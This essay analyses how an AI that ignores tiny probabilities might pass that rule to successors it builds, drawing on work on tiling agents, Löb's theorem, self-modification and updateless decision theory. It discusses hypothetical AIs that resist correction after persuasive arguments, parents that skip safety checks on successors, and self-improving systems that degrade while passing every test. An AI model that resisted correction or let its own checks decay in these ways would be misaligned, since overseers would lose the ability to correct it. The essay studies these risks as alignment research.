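Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and has a threshold of 1 in 100,000. From the start it sees these possibilities:

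- Ordinary accidents have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and cost 1,000 units.
- A hidden defect, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, would cost a billion units.
- An alarm will go off if the defect exists, but it is nine times as likely to go off falsely. After the alarm, the probability of the defect is therefore 10 per cent.
- Shutting the plant down would prevent the disaster and cost 500 units.

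When a single-decision discounter hears the alarm, it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing a billion units. That probability is far above its threshold, so it shuts down the plant at once.

Armstrong's whole-policy agent decides in advance what it will do if the alarm sounds. The chance that the defect exists is a hundred times smaller than the agent's threshold, so the agent treats the billion-unit loss as equal to the worst loss it does count, 1,000 units. With the loss capped at that figure, a plan to shut down when the alarm sounds has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 500 units and a 9 in 10 million chance of wasting 500 units. The agent therefore plans to keep the plant running, and it sticks to that plan when the alarm sounds, even though it now believes there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

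This depends on how many other disasters the agent foresees. If the plant might have any of 1,000 independent defects of this kind, each with its own alarm, the combined probability is about 1 in 10,000, which the agent counts in full. It will then plan to respond to most of the alarms, but it needs to respond to only about 900. The remaining 100, perhaps chosen arbitrarily, have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 100,000, so the agent can ignore them and go back to treating those disasters as ordinary accidents.

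The same stubbornness can protect an AI from bad arguments. Suppose a clever argument that accepting correction would be astronomically bad raises the AI's credence in that view from one in a billion to one in a hundred. A single-decision discounter would begin to resist correction. A whole-policy discounter uses the probabilities it had at the start, when the chance that it would hear such an argument and the view would be true was at most one in a billion. It therefore continues to accept correction, as long as the losses it does count are of ordinary size. Its builders cannot easily get this protection without also making it ignore real alarms, because the agent treats good and bad evidence for an improbable claim in the same way.

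Razdan defends something close to this deafness on different grounds. Razdan proposes setting the threshold at the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed, perhaps 10^-10 for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis once it falls below this threshold, because a malfunction would always explain the evidence better. This claim is too strong. If a lottery draws one number from a trillion, the probability of any particular number is 10^-12, a hundred times lower than Razdan's figure. An agent that reads the winning number can still be almost certain of it, because a malfunction would have been no more likely to show that number than any other.

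Razdan's basis for the threshold nevertheless gives a parent another reason to change it, since a more reliable successor would have a lower threshold. Razdan adds that a group of independent agents could use a lower threshold than any member. If three agents each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least two would fail is about 3 in a trillion. Copies of one AI would share many of its faults, so their failures would not be independent. A parent that lowered the threshold by treating them as independent could be badly wrong.

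### Handing down a fixed cap

Instead of choosing a threshold for its successor, the parent could give it the utility caps it has already calculated. This might seem the easiest option, since Armstrong's agent maximises a capped utility once it has chosen its policy. *Closest stable alternative preferences* reports that an agent which nearly maximises one utility function may turn into a true maximiser of a different one, and replacing the threshold with caps would be an example.

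At the chemical plant, the successor would inherit a cap of 1,000 units on losses. If it began work after the alarm, it would value the danger at 10 per cent of 1,000, or 100 units, and would not give up 500 units to shut the plant down. It would do so only if the probability of the defect rose above one half, even if the defect could cause a loss of a trillion units. The cap is based on the parent's early judgement of what was likely, which is out of date by then.

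A successor that inherited the procedure for setting the caps would behave differently. Starting afresh after the alarm, it would find that the billion-unit loss had a probability of 10 per cent, lower its floor to that level, and shut down the plant. The parent, judging from the start, would consider this a mistake, but one with an expected loss of only 0.0004 units. It would prefer the fixed cap if both designs were equally easy to build, but almost any saving in effort would lead it to choose the inherited procedure instead.

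Fixed caps would also make the successor undervalue opportunities. If the parent's best plan had a negligible chance of gaining more than 1,000 units, the successor would inherit 1,000 as its cap. If it later found a guaranteed way to gain a million units, it would value that discovery at no more than 1,000. A successor that inherited only the numbers would therefore have the kind of fixed limit that Armstrong's design was meant to avoid.

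### What counts as the same rule

Suppose a parent ignores probabilities below one in a million in each decision and expects to make 1,000 independent decisions. At worst, it has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of suffering a loss whose probability it ignored. A successor that makes a billion decisions with the same threshold could suffer about 1,000 such losses. The successor therefore tolerates a million times as much risk over its lifetime, even though the rule in its code is unchanged.

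To keep the lifetime risk at 1 in 1,000, the parent would have to lower the threshold to one in a trillion. The successor would then give weight to one-in-a-billion theories that its parent ignored, including the one that implies it should resist correction. When the number of decisions changes, a parent can preserve either the threshold or the lifetime risk, but not both.

Whole-policy discounting avoids the conflict for a single successor because it applies the threshold once, however many decisions there are. With a line of successors, it is unclear whose decisions belong to the policy, much as *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* leaves open whether the relevant lifetime is that of one agent, its species or something else. If the parent counts the decisions of every later generation and expects the line to continue indefinitely, n in the formula has no limit and t/n falls towards zero.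 In that limit, successors that each make one decision would behave as expected-utility maximisers towards dangers that recur independently. The parent would still want them to ignore remote possibilities that are true for all of them or for none, but they could do so only if their design distinguished those possibilities from recurring dangers.

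## The case that the rule will be lost through neglect or error

A parent AI could want its successor to ignore tiny probabilities but fail to pass the rule on because of a copying error. Most agents would weigh the expected harm from a bad copy against the effort of preventing one. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold may leave the bad copy out of that comparison. No source makes this argument, but it follows from the definitions.

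### Ignoring the loss of the rule

Suppose a parent has a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and can build its successor in two ways. A quick build has a 1-in-2,000 chance of leaving the rule out by mistake. A checked build removes that chance but adds a certain loss of 0.01 units. Without the rule, the successor would resist correction, which the parent counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from the quick build is therefore 0.5 units, fifty times the loss from checking. But because 1 in 2,000 is below the threshold, the parent ignores the possible loss, however large, and skips the check to save 0.01 units.

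The relevant probability is the chance that the design lacks the rule multiplied by the chance that the successor meets a case where this makes a difference. If there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone will offer the successor a bad gamble, the parent could think it 5 per cent likely that the copy is faulty and still skip checking it, because the combined chance is 1 in 2,000, which could be below its threshold. If the chance of an offer is itself below the threshold, the parent ignores the loss even when it is certain that the design lacks the rule. It would then leave the rule out for any small saving, such as a slightly shorter program. A parent that expects bad gambles to be common has a reason to keep the rule, but offers like the mugger's are rare.

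The result also depends on how the parent divides up the outcomes, as it did with the ten kinds of retraining failure. Suppose each of the five points that a faithful copy must settle has an independent 1-in-3,000 chance of going wrong. A parent that treats each as a separate outcome ignores all five, even though the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 1 in 600.

### Losses that accumulate

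One skipped check does little harm. But if every generation runs the same independent risk, the probability that the rule survives n generations is

(1 − 1/2,000)^n

If each generation has a 0.05 per cent chance of losing the rule, the chance that the rule survives is about 95 per cent after 100 generations, 61 per cent after 1,000 and less than 1 per cent after 10,000. These figures assume that the rule never returns once it is gone, which is reasonable because maximisers prefer to build other maximisers.

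A thousand generations is far more than anyone has tested, even if each rewrite counts as a generation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports experiments with 15 self-edits in one system and 100 search iterations in another, and warns that these units are not comparable. If each edit had a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the rule, fewer than 1 per cent of 15-edit runs would lose it.

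The natural reply is that a parent should judge the whole line of successors at once. It would then see a 39 per cent chance of losing the rule within 1,000 generations, which it could not ignore. Looking three generations ahead would be enough in this example, because the combined risk would already be above 1 in 1,000. Checking every copy would use 10 units in all, while a 39 per cent chance of losing even 1,000 units is an expected loss of about 390. Pruss (2022) gives a similar reply, a form of whole-policy discounting, to a general objection to small-probability discounting. The objection is that someone who lived for ever and kept refusing the same small chance of a gigantic benefit would almost surely miss out on infinite value.

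This reply works if the parent can choose a plan for the whole line. If each generation decides for itself whether to check, one parent's check raises the chance that the rule survives 1,000 generations only from 60.65 to 60.68 per cent, or by about 1 in 3,300. A parent that applies the rule to the difference its own choice makes will ignore that improvement. If every later parent reasons the same way, none of them will check.

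*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a problem of this kind from a working paper by Kosonen. An asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people have many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to work. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities and considers each defence separately launches none, although launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen argues that people should instead consider the probability that their collective effort will succeed. A commenter objects that nobody controls what everyone else does, so it is unclear why the collective probability should guide one person's choice.

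A parent AI has more control than a person in that position, because it designs the next decision-maker. It could instruct its successor to check every copy and to pass the instruction on. But a successor that considered only its own build would see the check as wasted effort, and might leave the instruction out of the next design.

Under tail discounting, by contrast, the parent runs the check (this too is a deduction). If the rule already has a 39 per cent chance of being lost, the loss is too likely to belong to the tail, so the parent counts the 1-in-3,300 improvement in full and values it at about 0.3 units. Difference-making discounting, which protected the AI in the earlier correction example, leads to neglect here.

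### Agents that choose slightly wrongly

A parent judging a whole line of successors has to foresee how later generations will act and choose well on that basis. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what can happen when an agent does this imperfectly. Its model comes from Everitt and colleagues, who showed that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself.

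At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. Each step brings between 0 and 1 units of utility. The agent cares less about later steps, so it multiplies the utility of step k by γ^(k−1), where γ is a number below 1. The discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 units if γ is 0.99.

Tětek and colleagues compared four flaws. In the table, d is the size of the error, and the examples use d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

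| Flaw | Limit on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices fall up to d short of the best | The smaller of d/γ^(k−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 units at step 1, rising to 100 by step 918 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to d at each step | 2d/(1 − γ) | 2 units at every step |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to d | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − d)) | 99.5 units at every step |
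| It cares too little about later steps | Depends on the correct and incorrect values of γ | Does not grow with time |

Imperfect choice is the only case in which the limit on the loss grows over time. A loss of L at step k is worth γ^(k−1) × L at the start. The agent's first choice is at most d short of the best, so γ^(k−1) × L cannot exceed d, and L cannot exceed d/γ^(k−1).

The paper includes an agent that comes close to this limit. At every step it hands over to a new policy. With the figures in the table, these policies earn 1 unit per step until about step 917 and nothing afterwards. At the start, the agent accepts this plan because the loss is so distant that it values it at only about 0.01 units. By step 918 it has lost everything it could still have gained. If an agent had the same flaw but could not rewrite itself, it would never fall more than 0.01 units short.

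The other three flaws do not become worse, because the agent still chooses the best policy according to what it believes and values, so it never rewrites itself in a way that it expects to make things worse. But the loss can be large from the start, as the figure for mistaken beliefs shows.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no operator can correct it.

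### Which error a threshold resembles

The paper does not discuss probability thresholds, and the closest topic it covers is imperfect choice. One of its examples (after correcting two labels swapped in the printed version) concerns an observation with a probability of d × (1 − γ), or 1 in 10,000 with the same figures. The agent may choose a successor that acts well unless it makes this observation, in which case it acts uselessly. The useless behaviour would lose 99 units, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, which is within the permitted error. A discounter could choose the same successor because it ignored the chance of this observation.

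A discounter resembles an imperfect chooser only when there is a limit to what can be lost. The imperfect chooser in this model can overlook a loss only if its probability multiplied by its size is small, whereas a discounter considers only the probability. When at most 100 units are at stake, an agent that ignores a one-in-a-million possibility loses at most 0.0001 units on average, so the two behave similarly. If the stakes have no upper limit, a discounter can fall short of the best expected utility by any amount.

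The exponential growth comes from caring less about later steps, not from ignoring rare events. If γ were 1, d/γ^(k−1) would stay at d. If γ were 0.9 instead of 0.99, an error of 0.01 could lead to a total loss by step 67. Caring less about later steps also weakens the reply that a parent would notice the 39 per cent risk to its line. With γ at 0.99 per generation, a loss in the thousandth generation has about 1/23,000 of the weight of an immediate one. The parent would count the risk but care very little about the later part of it.

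A wrong utility function and a wrong value of γ have little in common with a threshold. Mistaken beliefs are a closer match for an agent that rounds down small probabilities when forming its beliefs, as Rethink Priorities suggests. Tětek and colleagues' limit for mistaken beliefs doesn't grow, but their model requires the agent to give every possible observation a probability above zero. An agent that rounds a probability all the way to zero gives no weight to what its successor would do after that observation, so it could approve a successor that would then act badly.

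Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew about its own flaws would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They note that this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its flaws would be subject to the same error. Similarly, a discounter could know that it tends to skip checks on its successors and still ignore the consequences if their probability was below its threshold.

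### Whether failures have to accumulate

The rule's chance of survival falls to 61 per cent after 1,000 generations because each generation runs a separate risk. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argues that a self-modifying AI should avoid risks of this kind. It considers statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the AI's goals. A thousand correct mathematical proofs are as safe as one, because they can fail only if their shared axioms are false, in which case they may all fail together. If that shared risk were 1 in 2,000, the rule would have a 99.95 per cent chance of surviving any number of generations.

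Participants in the 2013 discussion disagreed about whether this required proofs. One pointed out that the chance of failure only has to fall quickly enough. If it is 1 per cent for the first change, 0.1 per cent for the next, then 0.01 per cent and so on, the total chance of failure stays below 2 per cent. Another asked why independent chances would fall like that.

A third participant suggested using a supermartingale, a random process whose expected value never rises. The idea was to balance every step towards failure with an equally likely step away from it. Another participant explained this with a civilisation that controls some share, X, of the resources in its universe and perishes if X reaches zero. If the expected value of X never falls, its average after any number of steps is at least as high as at the start. Since X cannot exceed 1, the probability of survival must be at least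 the starting value of X. A civilisation that begins with 90 per cent of the resources therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. (In this version the expected value never falls, so the process is technically a submartingale.)

The participant who gave this explanation thought it mostly restated the problem, since it included no way to keep the expected value from falling. The reply was that the explanation could still lead to useful designs, such as an AI that takes a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky's side also doubted that testing could provide the guarantee, because results from one setting may not hold in another.

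In the civilisation's case, if X starts at 0.9 and each step has a 1-in-2,000 chance of ruin, X must rise slightly at each step without ruin to keep its expected value constant. It would reach its maximum of 1 after about 211 steps and could not compensate for any further risk. The risk therefore cannot stay constant, and a line of successors would have to become steadily more reliable.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the risk fall. The system tests each proposed change on fresh data and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. Each test has its own allowance for error, and the allowances add up to a fixed total. For a total of 1 in 1,000, one schedule allows a 1-in-2,000 chance of error on the first test, 1 in 6,000 on the second and about 1 in a billion on the thousandth. The probability of ever accepting a change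 that is not an improvement is then at most 1 in 1,000, whether or not the errors are independent. Stricter tests need more data, but by the paper's formula the thousandth needs only about twice as much as the first to have a 90 per cent chance of approving an improvement of the same size.

This partly explains why the chances would fall, but the guarantee covers only the score and the kinds of situation used in the test. If tempting long shots arise once in ten million situations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of including even one, so a test of the rule would have to include them deliberately. Wu and colleagues also assume that the AI cannot rewrite the testing procedure or its record of the allowances.

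In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show how an AI can deteriorate while passing every test. In one version of their example, a program can solve 100 tasks but scores zero because it exceeds the time limit on all of them. Each update makes its solution to one task fast enough to count, but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates, its score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. No update is an attempt to cheat. The test misses the damage because it stops before the slow solutions finish.

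A rule for rare offers could disappear in a similar way if each update improved everyday performance and removed a little of the code that handled those offers. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a larger budget, which would reveal the lost solutions in their example. A discounter that judged one update at a time might refuse to run such a test, because it would mainly find failures whose probability the discounter already ignored.

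## Whether a parent can trust a successor it cannot predict

A parent AI that tests its successor learns only how the successor behaves in the cases the parent thought to test. But all four views of what happens to the rule assume that the parent can judge how the successor will behave in general. This was easy in the examples so far, because the parent could work out each of the successor's choices itself. A more capable successor will make choices that its parent could not have worked out, so the parent needs another reason to trust it.

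### Trust in a general property

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because anyone able to do that could have played as well as the machine. But they knew it searched for moves leading to winning positions, which gave them good reason to expect it to play well.

A parent that could foresee every choice of a more intelligent successor would have to be just as intelligent itself, so it can reason about the successor only in general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). They argue that the usual framework of expected utility fails to reflect this principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the failure to Bayesian decision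 theory's assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which would leave nothing for a successor to work out.

For a discounter, the general property might be that the successor always picks the option with the best discounted score. The parent could try to write a program that checks any proposed design for this property. But Moser and colleagues prove that no checking program can always finish and also accept exactly the designs that improve on the present AI. If such a checker existed, someone could write a design that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong.

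The same problem applies to a checker that uses randomness, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time on each design, and to one that only has to find a single improvement in a list of proposals. The proof extends to any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as some programs score higher than others. It should therefore cover whether a program follows the rule, though Moser and colleagues do not discuss that case. A design could run the checker on itself and become an expected-utility maximiser if approved.

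The parent has an easier task than this, because it doesn't need to recognise every good design. It can reject any design it is unsure of and build one whose good behaviour it can prove.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can first prove that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as those of ordinary arithmetic. It would like to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. (For a discounter, "safe" could mean "best by the discounted score".) The parent has to reason as follows:

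1. Building the successor is safe if every action b that the successor might take is safe.
2. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take b only if T contains a proof that b is safe.
3. The parent must therefore prove that if T contains a proof that b is safe, then b is safe.

Anyone who trusts T would accept step 3, but the parent cannot prove it in general, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement A, if T can prove "if T proves A, then A", then T can prove A itself. The parent can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that it can prove safe directly. It would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. If T could prove step 3 for every action, it would also prove that plainly dangerous actions are safe.

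The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Suppose T can prove "if T proves A, then A". If T proved L, it could also prove that it proves L, and from these it could prove A. By the supposition, A would then be true. So if T proves L, then A, which is equivalent to L. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves L, and therefore A.

A parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose T0 is ordinary arithmetic, T1 is T0 plus an axiom that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent using T5 can prove that a successor using T4 will take only safe actions. That successor can trust one that uses T3, but after five generations the line reaches an agent using T0, which cannot approve another successor of this kind. Starting with T1000 only delays this, and each generation can prove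 fewer actions safe than its parent could.

The obstacle also affects agents that reason about knowledge and belief instead of formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Many of them assume that whatever an agent knows is true. That assumption satisfies the premise of Löb's theorem for every statement, so the agent could prove anything. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

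### Remedies within logic

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows why it isn't enough to relax the rule so that a proof that an action is *provably* safe also permits the action. An agent might prove that either an action is safe or there is a proof that it is safe. Proving either one would permit the action, but the agent has proved neither, so the relaxed rule still doesn't permit the action. Extending the theory to describe the truth of its statements doesn't help, because a theory that can do this for all its own statements is inconsistent.

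Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep a line of successors going in their 2013 paper, which was announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One uses an endless sequence of theories, each able to prove that the next is reliable for the statements the agents need. The line therefore never reaches a last theory, although every successor still has a weaker one than its parent. Another, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the theory's fixed level with an unspecified whole number, κ. An agent can trust conclusions that hold for κ − 1, and because κ has no fixed value, the parent and the successor can run the same code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

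Agents that trust their successors too easily can fail in a different way, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose a line of agents succeeds if any of them ever presses a button. If each agent trusts the next to make sure the button gets pressed, each can decline to press it, and nobody ever does. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason may be logically consistent and still put off a task forever.

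The 2013 paper also contained an admittedly very crude extension to uncertain environments. According to *Embedded Agency*, results of this kind cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers. A satisficer can trust a successor more easily because it can rely on an average. If every action the successor might take has an expected utility of at least 100, then so does building the successor. A maximiser, by contrast, needs to know that the successor's action will be at least as good as every alternative.

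*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) continues work on the logical version by considering a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program at first cannot prove itself safe, but a small change lets it trust itself.

### Probability in place of proof

Demski and colleagues start instead from Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The classical proof assumes that whenever T proves something, T can also prove that it has done so. An agent that reasons about its own probabilities can only come close to this. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.99, it can be almost certain that this probability is above 0.989, or even 0.9899, but it must always leave some margin.

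That margin stops the proof. The sentence L is now equivalent to "if the probability of L is at least 0.99, then A". The same reasoning as before might show that A follows if the probability of L is at least 0.991. That would not quite prove L, which also covers probabilities between 0.99 and 0.991. A smaller margin would leave a smaller gap.

A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem does not carry over. The agent can be certain that it gives a contradiction a probability below 0.001, so it knows that the claim "this contradiction has a probability of at least 0.99" is false. A false claim implies anything, so the agent can prove that if the contradiction has a probability of at least 0.99, then the contradiction is true. If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent would have to accept the contradiction, but it rejects it.

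All this requires an agent to have a consistent way to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in 2013 that one exists. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about their paper, cautioned that this had not resolved the obstacle, because the theory still lacked a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Demski and colleagues also note that the system is not computationally feasible, and that Armstrong removed an objection to probabilistic trust without proving that any particular agent would trust its successor.

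Because of this margin, it may matter how an AI discounts small probabilities, though no source discusses this. An AI that keeps exact beliefs and applies its threshold only to decisions can ignore a smaller margin and still reason consistently. An AI that rounds small probabilities to zero when it forms its beliefs, as Rethink Priorities suggests, might remove the margin that stops Löb's proof, and the obstacle could then return.

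### A theorem for agents that choose one response at a time

We can learn little about trust from Demski and colleagues' theorem about UDT 1.1, because that agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately and may not know what it will do in other situations. It is still updateless, because it judges each response by the probabilities it had at the start.

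An agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before asking again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected value. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. A proof that UDT 1.0 never prefers to modify itself must exclude cases like this.

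Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good to the agent. They find the resulting theorem unsatisfying, because the agent's trust in itself comes directly from the assumption that its choices are good. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, in a different situation, and the new response cannot itself be a self-modification.
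- Fine-grained fairness: rewriting itself to force a later response is worth exactly as much to the agent as an action that looks the same from outside, given that it would make that later response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects that leaving the later response to be "whichever one belongs to the best pair of responses" will be at least as good as the best pair it can name.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response it would choose later, considering that choice alone, is the one that belongs to the best pair.
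- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule later, though it need not know what the rule will select.

Suppose the agent is considering an action now that would rewrite its response to some later situation. The proof goes as follows:

1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as acting in the same outward way now and making the new response later.
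2. That pair of responses can be worth no more than the best pair in which the agent does not modify itself now.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the later response to be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, this is the response the agent would choose later by itself.
5. The agent already knows that it will choose that way, so the value in step 3 is just the value of the best ordinary action now.

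The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action, so the agent never strictly prefers it. Unlike the UDT 1.1 proof, this one largely follows the Vingean principle, because the agent relies on how it will decide rather than on a prediction of what it will do.

Demski and colleagues admit several weaknesses. They restrict self-modification severely, although they expect even realistic theorems to require some limit. An agent that changes itself permanently can't learn how good the change was, because it never sees all the consequences. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the problem of self-referential probability. Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

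### Testing the theorem on a discounter

No source applies this theorem to an agent that ignores tiny probabilities. The analysis here replaces expected utility with the capped score from Armstrong's design and checks whether the assumptions still hold. As in world W3, the AI will receive two offers. Each is a separate 0.75-in-a-million chance of a million units, at a price of 0.01 units, and the AI makes each decision without knowing the other. With a threshold of one in a million, the possible scores are:

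| | Buys the other coupon | Refuses the other coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Buys this coupon | 1.48 | −0.01 |
| Refuses this coupon | −0.01 | 0 |

The best pair of responses is to buy both, although neither coupon is worth buying alone.

But suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that it will buy the other coupon. If it buys this one, its overall chance of winning is 0.75 × (1 + q) in a million, which exceeds the threshold only if q is more than one-third. If q is lower, the AI refuses both coupons, so it was right to doubt that it would buy the other. Action coordination fails because the response it chooses by itself is not part of the best pair. The AI would rather buy the first coupon and rewrite itself to buy the second, since that plan scores 1.48.

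An expected-utility maximiser buys both coupons without coordinating, because each adds 0.74 units with or without the other. The coupon prizes add up, unlike the payoffs from the red and green buttons, which depend on the combination of choices. The need to coordinate on the coupons therefore comes entirely from the threshold.

The AI could avoid the problem if its second decision took the first into account. If it remembered buying one coupon and didn't yet know the result, it would see a combined chance of 1.5 in a million and buy the other. But if the first coupon had already lost, an AI that updated on the loss would see only a 0.75-in-a-million chance and refuse. A parent can also fix the plan in advance or lower the successor's threshold, but either way it changes the design because it doesn't trust an exact copy.

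Faith in joint argmax can fail even when the parent knows exactly how good every option is. Suppose the successor will choose between a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a billion units and a certain 1,500 units. Both options score 1,500, and the parent thinks the successor is equally likely to choose either. To the parent, the chance of winning the billion is then only 0.75 in a million, low enough that it caps that prize at 1,500. The parent is left with roughly an even chance of 1,500 units, which scores about 750. It would give up almost 750 units to fix either option in advance.

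A maximiser would value the successor at 1,500 and have no reason to interfere. The discounter gives its successor a lower score merely because it can't predict which of two equally good actions the successor will take. The averaging argument that helps a satisficer also fails in this example. If the parent requires a discounted score of at least 1,000, each of the successor's possible actions meets the requirement, but the successor as a whole does not.

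Unpredictability can also make a successor look safer than it is. Suppose the successor is equally likely to do something harmless or to take a 1.5-in-a-million risk of losing a billion units. The parent puts the chance of the loss at 0.75 in a million and ignores it. If the parent knew the successor would take the risk, it would count an expected loss of 1,500 units.

Despite these examples, a discounter may still be able to trust its successor if all the successor's choices involve probabilities far above the threshold. The capped score is then close to ordinary expected utility, and the theorem's assumptions are about as reasonable as they are for a maximiser. The failures occur near the threshold, where the rule makes a difference.

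### Whether learning could supply the trust

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption that Demski and colleagues compared to knowing the quality of an unknown chess move. It lets the agent underestimate the best pair by up to some amount ε. To the agent, rewriting itself can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the error does not grow in the rest of the proof. The paper also shows that if the agent faces its decisions repeatedly and learns what they are worth, the average error tends to zero.

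An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it erred by one unit on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make seven errors in the first million rounds, for an average error of seven in a million. The paper's guarantee also requires the agent's responses in different situations to be independent in a certain sense. In the paper's counterexample, option X is better than option Y whatever the agent does elsewhere. X is worth 0.9 and Y 0.8 in the good case, and X is worth 0.2 and Y 0.1 in the bad case. But if choosing X is a sign that the agent is in the bad case and choosing Y is a sign that it is in the good one, X looks worth 0.2 and Y looks worth 0.8. The paper suggests settling for a weaker guarantee or requiring the agent to explore its options.

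Learning helps a discounter less. The coupon problem arises even when the AI knows the exact odds and prizes, so better estimates would not remove it. Rare prizes are also hard to learn about. An AI that bought both coupons 100,000 times would have only about a 14 per cent chance of seeing even one win. The paper's proof also uses utilities between 0 and 1, so a small error in a probability can do little damage, but discounting small probabilities was meant for cases where the stakes have no such limit.

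*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines a different general property, the ability of an agent that rewrites itself to keep learning reliably from limited data. The guarantees of learning survive if the full set of predictors the agent could reach by modifying itself has limited complexity. If that complexity can grow without limit, a series of sensible-looking changes can leave the agent with a predictor too complex to learn reliably from its data. A parent could enforce a limit on complexity without predicting its successor's decisions. The successor would then make better forecasts, but it could combine them with any rule for small probabilities.

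### Whose probabilities the threshold uses

A better-informed successor will assign different probabilities than its parent does, so one may ignore a possibility that the other considers likely enough to count. The parent must decide whether the successor should apply the rule to the parent's estimates or to its own.

Using the parent's estimates fits updateless decision theory, but those estimates may be poor. Demski and colleagues are especially concerned about computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things the agent could work out with more time. They start from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them, and observe that an agent's early beliefs under this method can be almost anything. Suppose a parent gives a probability of 1 in 10 million to a flaw in a mathematical argument, and its successor proves that the flaw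 exists. A successor bound to the parent's estimate would still ignore the flaw, even though the argument could never have been sound.

Demski and colleagues think an updateless agent should act on new information whenever that is advantageous, and illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging. The predictor's coin is biased by an unknown amount, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before deciding whether to pay $10 on heads. In one version, the predictor pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads after seeing those same tosses. The agent should then pay only if its estimate of the probability of heads, given the tosses, is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row its estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. In another version, the chance of getting the $100 depends on what the agent would have done across all the practice tosses it might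 have seen. The agent should then treat the coin as fair and pay regardless of the tosses it saw.

This suggests a general test for a maximiser. It can divide the future into branches, one for each thing it might observe, and work out the expected utility of each separately. If its decision in one branch has almost no effect on the others, it can simply use its latest information. Demski and colleagues have not yet found a way to make this work for computational uncertainty. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes Demski's research plans, reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, which Demski hopes to improve.

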